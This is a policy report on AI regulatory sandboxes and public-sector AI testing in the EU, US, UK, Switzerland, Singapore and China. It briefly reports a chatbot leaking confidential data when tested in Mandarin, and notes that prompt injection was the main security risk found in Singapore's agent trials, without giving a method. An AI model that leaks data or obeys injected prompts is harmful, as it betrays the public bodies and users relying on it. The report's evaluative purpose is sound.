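On 10 November 2026 the European Commission adopted common rules for all sandboxes under the Act. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* reproduces the explanatory part of these rules. When choosing applicants, authorities should consider how novel the system is, what legal or practical difficulty it faces, how much regulators would learn from it, and how it would serve the public interest. Small firms that meet the criteria should have priority. Small firms that qualify and public bodies should pay nothing apart from exceptional costs, while larger firms may have to cover the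 actual cost. Rejected applicants are entitled to reasons and can appeal.

These criteria favour systems that raise new legal questions, which are not always the most dangerous ones. An authority with few sandbox places could turn away a familiar kind of benefits software because regulators would learn little from it, even if its mistakes would hurt many people.

Once admitted, the start-up agrees on a sandbox plan with the authority. The plan covers the objectives, conditions, timetable, method and safeguards against the risks. A good plan for the allowance software would include a trial on past claims and an error rate at which the test stops. The Act requires "appropriate safeguards" but does not require a maximum error rate. A weaker plan could cover only whether the firm's documents satisfy the law.

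While the test runs, officials explain what the Act requires and help the firm look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The data protection authority takes part if the system uses personal data, as this one would. Article 59 also lets the firm reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves certain public interests, anonymous data would not be enough, and the processing leads to no decision about the people concerned. The start-up could therefore run old claims through its software without asking every claimant again.

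At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. If the firm asks, the authority also provides written proof of what the firm completed successfully. Regulators and certification bodies must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up their own checks to a reasonable extent. But the firm still has to show that its system complies with the Act, because leaving the sandbox does not count as approval.

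A city official who hears in a sales meeting that software "went through the national sandbox" may wrongly assume that this means somebody measured its errors. The exit report could correct that impression, but the public can see it only if both the firm and the authority agree. Authorities do have to publish annual reports, or abstracts of them, covering incidents and lessons from the whole programme.

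### Fines, damages and the power to stop a test

Article 57 of the EU AI Act protects sandbox participants from administrative fines under the Act if they follow the plan and the terms of participation, and act in good faith on the authority's guidance (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

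The firm remains liable for damage to other people. If the allowance software leads an office to wrongly refuse a disabled woman's application, and she loses several months' payments, the regulator might be unable to fine the start-up, but she could still seek compensation under ordinary liability law. She would have to know that the software contributed to the decision, and probably prove that it caused her loss.

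Fear of fines can make a firm hide problems from the regulator, so waiving fines encourages it to report them. Because the firm remains liable for damage, it still pays for careless experiments, at least when a victim can bring a case.

Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that appears during testing must be adequately mitigated. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the firm's participation, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. The authority also keeps its ordinary supervisory and corrective powers.

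The Act does not define how large a risk must be before an official intervenes. Under Article 57, authorities must also use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", which may make them slower to stop a promising project. An official could avoid much of this difficulty by writing a stopping rule into the plan before the firm spends money on the test.

### Testing on real people without a sandbox

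Article 60 lets firms test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Its requirements, listed in activeMind.legal's *Article 60*, are more specific than those for sandboxes.

The firm first submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. An understaffed authority could therefore approve a risky trial without reading the plan. It can still inspect the trial unannounced later, but by then members of the public are taking part.

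The firm must register the test in an EU database and can run it for up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and vulnerable participants must have suitable protection. If a serious incident occurs, the firm must report it and immediately reduce the danger. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it has done so, or end it. The firm also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly, and it is liable for any damage.

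Participants must give informed consent. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* defines this as free, specific and voluntary consent, given after people have learned everything about the test that bears on their decision. They receive a dated copy of their consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted.

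Freely given consent is harder to obtain in a benefits office than in a shop. A claimant who needs the money may worry that refusing will annoy the official who decides her case. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse. If claimants with complicated illnesses refuse more often, the software will look better in the trial than in ordinary use.

Another condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output. If a system refuses someone an allowance, the office can reverse the decision and pay the arrears. Because a missed heart attack cannot be reversed, an emergency triage system would need a different kind of trial, perhaps one in which doctors compare its recommendations with their own before anyone follows them.

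The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people concerned, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. The safest way to avoid harm would be for the police to run the software alongside their normal work without acting on its predictions. Firms register such tests in a part of the database that is closed to the public, so outsiders would find it hard to check them.

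### The 2026 changes and the new deadline

Every EU country originally had to have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can set up its own sandbox, share one with other countries, or join an existing one that gives its firms equivalent coverage.

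The Omnibus also lets the AI Office run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus expands real-world testing too. Article 60 now covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and a new Article 60a lets countries allow similar tests in sectors such as vehicles and aviation, under a mandatory plan agreed with the authorities.

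The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, employment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, firms in the first group will have four months to learn the rules before they apply. That is a short time for a complicated system, but under the old timetable the sandboxes and these duties would have started on the same day.

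Few countries were ready for the original date. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. Marcelin still considered Spain the most advanced in April 2026.

Others have held trial runs. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a simulated sandbox and a joint European pilot in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. The OECD reports that Luxembourg has brought together 11 authorities and innovation bodies in its scheme. Getting them to agree is much of the work, because one AI product can fall under privacy, cybersecurity and medical law at once.

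The EU is also promoting sandboxes beyond AI. On 4 December 2026, its member states agreed on common principles for them, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The AI Act's sandboxes are more limited, since they suspend fines but leave the Act's requirements in place.

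### Spain's 12 systems

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. It was meant to turn the EU AI Act's general requirements into steps a company could follow, and to find where those requirements were unclear. In December 2025 the country's AI supervision agency, AESIA, published introductory and technical guides based on the sandbox.

Hundreds of firms that never entered the sandbox can benefit from the guides. The guides are also evidence that regulators and companies learned how to apply the law. Judging whether the 12 systems became safer would require their error rates or incidents from before and after the programme, and neither Marcelin nor the OECD reports any.

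### Sweden's hypothetical tests

The Swedish pilot was for public agencies only, which makes it unusually relevant to government AI. Eight agencies took part at various stages, including the tax agency, the public employment service and the privacy regulator. They worked through four systems, one at a time:

| Round | System | Question the group concentrated on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests new occupations to jobseekers | Is it an AI system, and what must users be told? |
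| 2 | Summarises responses to government consultations | Which rules apply to the general-purpose model inside it? |
| 3 | Supports criminal investigations at the tax agency | What do the high-risk rules require? |
| 4 | Rates the risk that someone cannot pay their taxes | How risky is it, and what documents does it need? |

Each round took six to ten half-day meetings. Lawyers, developers and managers listened to a description of the planned system, looked at a sketch and discussed a fixed set of questions. The questions were hypothetical, and the answers were not binding. The group did not discuss data protection, cybersecurity or Swedish law, and the method did not include running the software on cases.

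The participants concluded that the Act was manageable. According to eSam, it is mostly about keeping things in order, and an agency will often need better routines and records more than different technology. This is encouraging for compliance, but compliance does not prove that a system makes good decisions, since an agency could keep excellent records of a system that misjudges one taxpayer in ten.

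The pilot found that a transcription tool may not be high-risk on its own, but becomes part of a high-risk system if investigators use it on interviews. The agency then has to show that the whole system meets the stricter rules, but the supplier may refuse to explain how it trained the tool. eSam writes that the requirements then become impossible to follow in practice. The same problem could affect any office that buys AI in parts.

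Some participants also expected a sandbox to offer more than conversation, such as computing power or technical checks on whether a dataset contains personal information. A firm may also expect proof that its whole system is legal. A sandbox that examines only one or two questions will disappoint such a firm, but examining everything could take so long that nobody applies. eSam warns that long queues would make the sandbox an obstacle.

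### Britain

Britain has no general AI law, so regulators of particular fields run its existing sandboxes. The FCA runs the one for finance, and the data protection regulator runs another. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, has tested AI medical devices in its AI Airlock programme since 2024. These schemes mainly give supervised advice, although the FCA can also waive some of its rules.

The MHRA's newest scheme is the one most directly concerned with safety testing. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), published on 23 November, announces a sandbox for exploring how to evaluate and regulate the safety measures in digital mental health products. A chatbot for depressed patients needs tests that barely exist yet, such as one for whether it detects that a user is suicidal when they never mention suicide. A regulator that develops such a test with a few firms could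 later require it for all firms.

In October 2025 the UK government proposed a much broader sandbox, the AI Growth Lab. It would let firms test AI under supervision while the government temporarily changed or suspended particular rules that hindered the tests. The first candidate sectors were healthcare, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing. Ministers said that some protections, including those for safety and fundamental rights, would not be changed or suspended. The Growth Lab would need new legislation because regulators cannot set aside most laws by themselves.

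### Utah, Texas, Delaware and Congress

American schemes rely more on waivers. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. These can lower penalties, give a company time to correct a violation, or relax a state rule during the trial.

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement under which Doctronic's AI would renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Before the AI worked alone, doctors would review 250 renewals in each class of medicine, whereas the AI Act sets no number for human checking. Still, 250 is a modest sample. Even if the doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could be up to about 1.2 per cent, which would be too high for a drug that is dangerous in the wrong dose.

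Texas included a sandbox in its AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Approved firms can test a system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or permissions otherwise required, and the state may not punish them for breaking a rule it has waived. The law's core bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm, still apply. Applicants must describe the system's likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety. Once approved, they must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback.

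Delaware is at an earlier stage. In 2025 its legislature told the state's AI commission to develop a sandbox framework for AI agents.

At the federal level, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let AI companies ask the White House science office to have federal rules waived or modified for two years, with renewals up to a total of ten years. Applicants would have to explain how they would handle risks to health, safety and consumers, and report harmful incidents within days. Ten years is very long for a test, and a company with a waiver for that long would, for most purposes, be operating under a different law.

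The table sorts the schemes by what they mainly offer.

| Scheme | Mainly offers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Supervised advice, with protection from fines | Due in every member state by 2 August 2027; Spain's opened in 2025 |
| Swedish pilot | Legal discussion | Final report in February 2026 |
| FCA sandbox | Supervised advice and some waivers | Running since 2016 |
| MHRA AI Airlock | Supervised advice and testing | Running; mental health scheme announced in November 2026 |
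| UK AI Growth Lab | Waivers | Proposed in October 2025 |
| Utah | Waivers and reduced penalties | Running since 2024 |
| Texas | Waivers | Law in force since January 2026 |
| Delaware | Not yet settled | Legislature ordered a framework in 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act | Waivers of federal rules | Bill introduced in September 2025 |

### Do sandboxes make products safer?

The best evidence on sandboxes is about fundraising. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements compared British financial start-ups that entered the FCA's sandbox with similar firms that had not. In 2020 they reported that entry raised the amount of capital a firm attracted by about 15 per cent and its chance of attracting any by about half. They thought this was because investors trusted the firms more and worried less about regulation.

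Investors' trust is only indirectly related to safety. Investors may fund a company that has a regulator's attention because that attention improves the product, or because it makes trouble with the regulator less likely. Customers benefit in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

Marcelin lists safer products among the main benefits of sandboxes, citing a supporting World Bank report on financial technology. This is plausible, since supervised tests can find faults. In a Singaporean pilot, for example, a chatbot that handled questions safely in English leaked confidential information when testers used Mandarin. But one discovered fault is not enough to estimate how many injuries or wrong decisions a programme prevents.

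The OECD acknowledges that the impact of AI sandboxes is hard to measure. It suggests tracking how quickly compliant products reach the market, whether rules become clearer, and whether laws and standards change as a result. A sandbox could do well on all three measures without its products making fewer mistakes.

A regulator could measure safety more directly by following products for two years after the tests and counting serious incidents. It would need a comparison group, perhaps applicants that only just missed a place, because regulators tend to pick the better-prepared firms. The main obstacle is small samples. If 3 of Spain's 12 systems later had a serious incident, compared with 6 of 12 similar systems outside the sandbox, the difference could easily be due to chance, so several countries would have to pool their results. The EU's common rules make pooling easier. They also allow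 an independent body to evaluate the sandboxes, but do not require one.

### Sandboxes as promotion

Article 57 of the EU AI Act gives AI sandboxes five aims: legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, learning for regulators, and faster access to the EU market. Preventing harm is not one of these aims, though authorities must address it when they run a sandbox. When they choose participants, they may also consider how a project would affect Europe's competitiveness. If a sandbox team needs firms to complete the program successfully to justify its budget, it has some of the same motives as a Chinese data bureau that needs successful scenarios.

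Critics disagree about whether this is a fault. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the EU's wider sandbox policy as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and largely welcomes it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) is more critical, arguing that constant experimentation makes the AI Act's rules less stable. Both could be right. Regulators may be right to drop a rule that fails in a sandbox, but if they hear mostly from firms that find the rule costly, they will learn more about its costs than about the harm it prevents.

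Others doubt that the sandboxes will attract enough firms to matter. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) identifies three problems: building enough capacity, coordinating the authorities, and making participation attractive to companies. These aims conflict, because the easiest way to attract companies is to ask less of them. The OECD reports that South Korea has found that very strict conditions put off small firms in particular.

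Competition between countries could add to that pressure. Marcelin warns that AI providers may deliberately choose the less stringent sandboxes. The European Commission's common criteria and the templates adopted by the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member states' representatives, are partly a response to this risk. They can standardize application forms across countries, but they cannot equalize the number of people in each country who know how to test a benefits system.

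## How do Chinese testbeds compare with Western practice?

Suppose a start-up has built software that screens benefit claims. In Spain, it could apply to the national sandbox, where officials would help it work out what the EU's AI Act requires. It would leave with a report but would still have to find a public office willing to use the software. In a Chinese city, it could respond to an entry in a scenario list and have the software in a benefits office within months, perhaps without meeting a regulator.

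The table compares regulatory sandboxes with scenario lists, using the schemes and cities with the clearest published terms.

| | Western regulatory sandboxes | Chinese scenario lists |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test a product and clarify the law | Find a supplier, and give a firm its first customer |
| Legal relief | From protection against fines (EU) to waived rules (Texas, Utah) | Usually none, though officials can adjust a rule for one scenario |
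| Test plan | Agreed with the authority (EU) | Not in the lists; office and supplier may agree on one later |
| Supervisor | A regulator | Usually the office that wants the system |
| Time limit | Set in the plan (EU); up to 36 months (Texas) | None in the lists |
| Power to stop | The authority can suspend a test (EU) | The office can reject the system or stop using it |
| Liability | The firm pays for damage (EU) | Not in the lists; Hefei may exempt some large companies |
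| Publication | Annual reports; a firm's own report only if it and the authority agree (EU) | The tasks, but rarely any test results |
| Scale | 12 systems in Spain | 110 opportunities in Xiamen; 1,044 scenarios in Futian |

Who supervises the test probably matters most for safety. Sandbox staff like successful projects, but they have no claimants waiting for the software, so they lose little by stopping a bad test. A Chinese office that opens a scenario may have proposed the task itself, and it usually also judges whether the result is good enough.

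That office does have one advantage, because its staff see failures first. They can switch a system off the same afternoon, while a regulator may hear about the problem weeks later. But Shenzhen's list set no conditions for switching a system off.

Chinese testbeds operate on a much larger scale. In *AI sandboxes and the private sector*, the Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that studies data policy, counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. If each held 12 systems, as Spain's did, they would hold 1,080 in total, about as many as the scenarios that Futian, a district of Shenzhen, has published. Scenarios and systems are different units, and a scenario can be as small as a robot dog carrying documents. Still, no sandbox team could supervise even a tenth of Futian's scenarios the way Spain supervised its 12 systems.

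The Datasphere Initiative found that products developed in a sandbox also often struggle to reach real use, particularly in another country. Scenario lists largely avoid this problem because each scenario starts with a customer, but this unfortunately makes it easier for systems that work badly to reach real use too.

### China's own sandboxes

China also has Western-style regulatory sandboxes. The central bank started one for financial technology in Beijing in December 2019 and later extended it to other cities. Banks and technology firms test new services on real customers under the central bank's supervision. In 2022 the market regulator and four other departments introduced a voluntary sandbox for new vehicle technology, such as automated driving. Both schemes cover products that companies sell, but neither supervises purchases by government bodies such as a city's permit office.

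In 2026, Chinese scholars were still discussing how to design a sandbox system for AI in general. *From Static to Agile* (吕, 陈 and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI sandboxes operate in nine countries. It describes a cycle in which the authorities set broad goals, participants experiment on their own, supervisors give feedback, and everyone then reviews and adjusts the rules. It recommends that China build sandboxes sector by sector, score applicants against measurable criteria, get government bodies to cooperate, and seek mutual recognition with other countries.

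Measurable admission criteria would make the choice of firms fairer, but a sandbox for benefits software would also need a measurable standard for deciding when a product can leave it.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox System and Its Enlightenment*, are more critical of the European model. They think it lowers companies' risks and improves supervision, but covers too few situations, offers limited protection from liability and encourages firms to seek favours from the officials who control admission. Scenario lists seem even more open to this kind of rent-seeking, because a firm that is selected gets a customer as well as advice.

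Xu and Zhang want better coordination between central and local regulators and clearer procedures from application to exit. They also want consumers to have a right to know about a test and to receive compensation. Compensation would help fill the gap over liability in scenario policy.

### American and European rules for government AI

A fairer comparison for Chinese public offices is with Western ones that use AI themselves. In the United States, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The memorandum covers nearly all federal agencies, but not national security systems. Agencies were still applying it in the autumn of 2026.

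Much of the memorandum resembles Chinese policy. In it, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to "lean forward" on adoption, remove bureaucratic obstacles and buy American AI. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Like the Beijing lawyers, OMB advises that contracts bar suppliers from training their commercial products on government data without permission.

The strict rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, and the tests must reflect expected real-world results. If the supplier won't share its model or data, the agency can query the system and study the answers, or send the supplier test cases and get the results back.

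The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process, describes the data, and considers possible harm to privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the system adds comments, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The comparison with the existing process could supply the baseline missing from China's October 2025 guidelines. However, the reviewer is less independent than an outside tester because they work for the same agency.

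After launch, the agency must monitor the system and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. It must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements. But the memorandum sets no maximum error rate, so an official could learn that a system wrongly refuses one claim in ten and still approve it.

The EU's AI Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider picks the thresholds, so they may be too generous, but it can't pick them after seeing the results. A public body that uses such a system must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database.

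| | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act | China's October 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-impact AI in most federal agencies | High-risk AI, public and private | Large models in government departments |
| Testing before use | Required; the agency chooses the method | Required of the provider, with thresholds set in advance | Called for; the department chooses the method |
| Impact assessment | Required, with a reviewer from inside the agency | Required of public bodies, for fundamental rights | No formal assessment |
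| Public inventory | Yearly list of each agency's AI uses | EU database, partly closed for policing and migration | No list of uses; CAC lists filed services |
| Waivers | From the agency's chief AI officer, with a public summary | Temporary, from a national authority, for exceptional reasons | No formal procedure |
| Force | Binding on agencies | Law, but the main duties for public benefits and policing start in December 2027 | Guidance without penalties of its own |

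On paper, both Western systems demand more than China's. Most of the European duties have not started, so they have no compliance record yet. The American record is mixed and dates only from April 2026.

### What American agencies did by the deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress.

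The Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and it filled in the compliance details for all of them. It took four others out of use, either retiring them or returning them to the pre-launch stage. This is the best evidence that the deadline changed what an agency did. But a completed form does not show how well a tool performs, and FedScoop reports no error rates.

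Other agencies had gaps. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact system. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search a database for a match.

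Some agencies met the deadline by reclassifying tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft office assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. Those decisions may well be correct, since neither kind of tool is normally used to decide anyone's rights, but agencies could also use reclassification to exempt a tool that is.

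In August 2026, for example, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic supplies the justification for the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the testing rules would not apply even though a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly affect who gets the job.

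In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). One official's remark doesn't describe every department, but an agency that exempts a tool because people check its work should be able to show that those people have time to check it. The AI Act has a similar exemption. A system that only prepares an assessment can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people.

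### Waivers, pilots and missing inventories

Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, after a written risk assessment, if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to the White House and publish a summary. Few agencies had used this power by April 2026.

Homeland Security has since gone further with a September 2026 directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the directive requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date for waivers. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's reporting duties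 should continue to apply to high-impact systems.

Pilots are exempt from the American requirements too, which makes them more like Chinese scenarios, but the American conditions are stricter. The pilot must be limited in size and length, the chief AI officer must certify it, and people must be able to opt out where possible. A Chinese city could adopt these conditions without slowing its list of scenarios much.

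Public inventories are useful only if agencies keep them properly. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have failed to meet even minimal standards. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Its officials could not explain the delay to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By April, the agency had identified no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general called for better classification of such uses.

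These failures are embarrassing, but outsiders could find them because American agencies have to publish lists. Nobody outside the Chinese government can make a similar count of the departments that followed the October 2025 guidelines, so we can't tell from the public record whether Chinese departments test more or less than American ones.

American agencies are also adopting AI quickly. Reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Agencies have been slower to learn from each other's purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that they collect lessons from buying AI. CDO Magazine reports that these lessons would include contract clauses that worked, and that all four agencies in the review agreed to share them. China's system of promoting model cases spreads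 products faster, but a shared collection of good contract clauses would do more to help officials reject bad ones.

### Zurich's permit tests

The Swiss canton of Zurich combines a public setting with structured testing. Since 2022 its sandbox has matched AI firms with public bodies that can provide data and a place to test. Lawyers, technical experts and supervisory authorities help with each project. Firms receive no money and no exemption from the law.

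The Canton of Zurich's *Build & Share* covers the second round of its sandbox, from 2024 to 2026. The sandbox team received 24 proposals, started eight projects and completed five. Three of the five included tests in real operation, covering an eye clinic, building permits and a railway bridge. Strict privacy rules prevented the fourth, on medical notes, from using patient data in a public hospital, so the team wrote guidance instead. The team found no suitable test partner for the fifth, on inspection robots.

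At the eye clinic, the team developed a framework for judging AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease. No commercial supplier met the public hospital's requirements, so the team built its own platform from open-source software. By contrast, the Shenzhen hospital that wanted an intensive-care model set no accuracy threshold in its scenario entry.

The permit project comes closest to the work of a Chinese government office. The Canton of Zurich's *AI for building permits* describes how the team tested AI models on real building applications, which the city of Kloten supplied with the applicants' consent. The team wrote questions about the plans, with a correct answer to each, and put the questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It asked every question three times to see whether the answers changed. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 10 against the correct one.

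The team ran 3,336 tests, which works out at 139 questions if every model received all of them three times. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Read labelled details, such as scale or floor area | Generally good, if the image is sharp enough |
| Recognise the type of plan, or tell buildings from green space | Reliable in most examples |
| Count clearly marked items, such as coloured fire doors | Good |
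| Count windows on a complicated façade | Prone to error |
| Measure distances, or check that many dimensions add up | Unreliable |
| Check a whole application in one step | Not realistic |

The team drew on these results to decide where to use AI. Its prototype for solar panels, heat pumps and charging stations uses ordinary if-then rules to work out which permit procedure applies, because the law already sets out how to decide this. It uses AI for smaller checks, such as whether the applicant has marked a heat pump on the plan. The prototype gives applicants this feedback before they submit, so they can correct mistakes without an official having to reject the application. An extensive AI check costs less than two Swiss francs per application.

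The study covered only a few building applications, and the AI judge may have made mistakes. The models tested, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the best available, so newer ones might manage some of the tasks these failed. The canton left the models' names out of its published comparison, as CAICT often does.

The canton did not set a pass mark either. It asked whether such checks needed 99 per cent accuracy or 95 per cent would be enough, but did not answer. Both figures are higher than the 80 per cent that Xiamen's Tong'an district wanted from its approval checker.

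The canton's legal rules are clearer about who decides. Officials may use AI to prepare a permit decision, but they need a specific legal basis to let it decide alone, and they must be able to explain the reasons for a decision. The canton is also preparing a public register of algorithmic systems that could affect people's fundamental rights.

Such careful work is hard to expand. Zurich completed ten projects in four years and invites proposals only about every 18 months. The Canton of Zurich acknowledges that going from five projects to fifty would take far more staff and organisation. The canton's economic affairs department runs the sandbox and also wrote the favourable report on it, so Zurich has not fully separated promotion from evaluation either.

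### Singapore's testers and agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot in February 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They made the scheme permanent that July, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

To enter, an application must use a large model, be in live use or intended for it, and offer a test that would teach the organisers something new. The test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. Testers consider risks such as invented facts, leaked data, malicious prompts, harm to health and weak human oversight. They examine the finished application rather than the model alone, so they could catch errors such as a benefits assistant repeating an outdated income limit.

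The scheme does not grant regulatory approval. Because each test has to add new knowledge, it may also have few places for cities that want to check an ordinary benefits chatbot after many others have tested similar ones. Those cities would have to hire a tester themselves, which is easier if the scheme helps the testing market grow.

Singapore also tested AI agents with Google for about four months from August 2025. These agents operate a computer through its screen, much as a person would. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three government uses:

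| Use | What the agent did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking government websites | Looked for faults that the testers had planted | Correctly found dead pages, filler text and wrong web addresses |
| Testing chatbots for safety | Ran many tests in different languages and formats | Reliable at scale and much less manual work, but "not entirely error free" |
| Applying for social assistance | Guided applicants or social workers through the forms | Able to guide them, with possible savings on helplines and corrections |

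Planting faults is a good method because the testers know what the agent should find. But the agency's summary includes no success rates for any of the three uses, so readers can't tell how many faults the agent missed or how often it gave an applicant bad guidance. Google also helped run the test and has an interest in a good result.

The chatbot tests may be the most useful for China's cities, which have far more systems than people to test them. An agent could ask a benefits chatbot thousands of questions overnight. People would still have to write the correct answers based on local rules and check a sample of the agent's grading.

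The participants also found risks, and the most prominent security problem was prompt injection. They suggested supplementing screenshots with other methods where crowded pages require greater accuracy. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends human approval before higher-risk actions and later review for lower-risk, reversible ones. Under that approach, an agent could fill in a draft application by itself but would need approval before rejecting an application.

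Singapore is preparing to give AI agents to around 150,000 public officers, as GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports. The government's technology agency is building a register of who owns each agent and what it does. If the register also included the date and result of each agent's last test, officials could see which agents nobody had tested.
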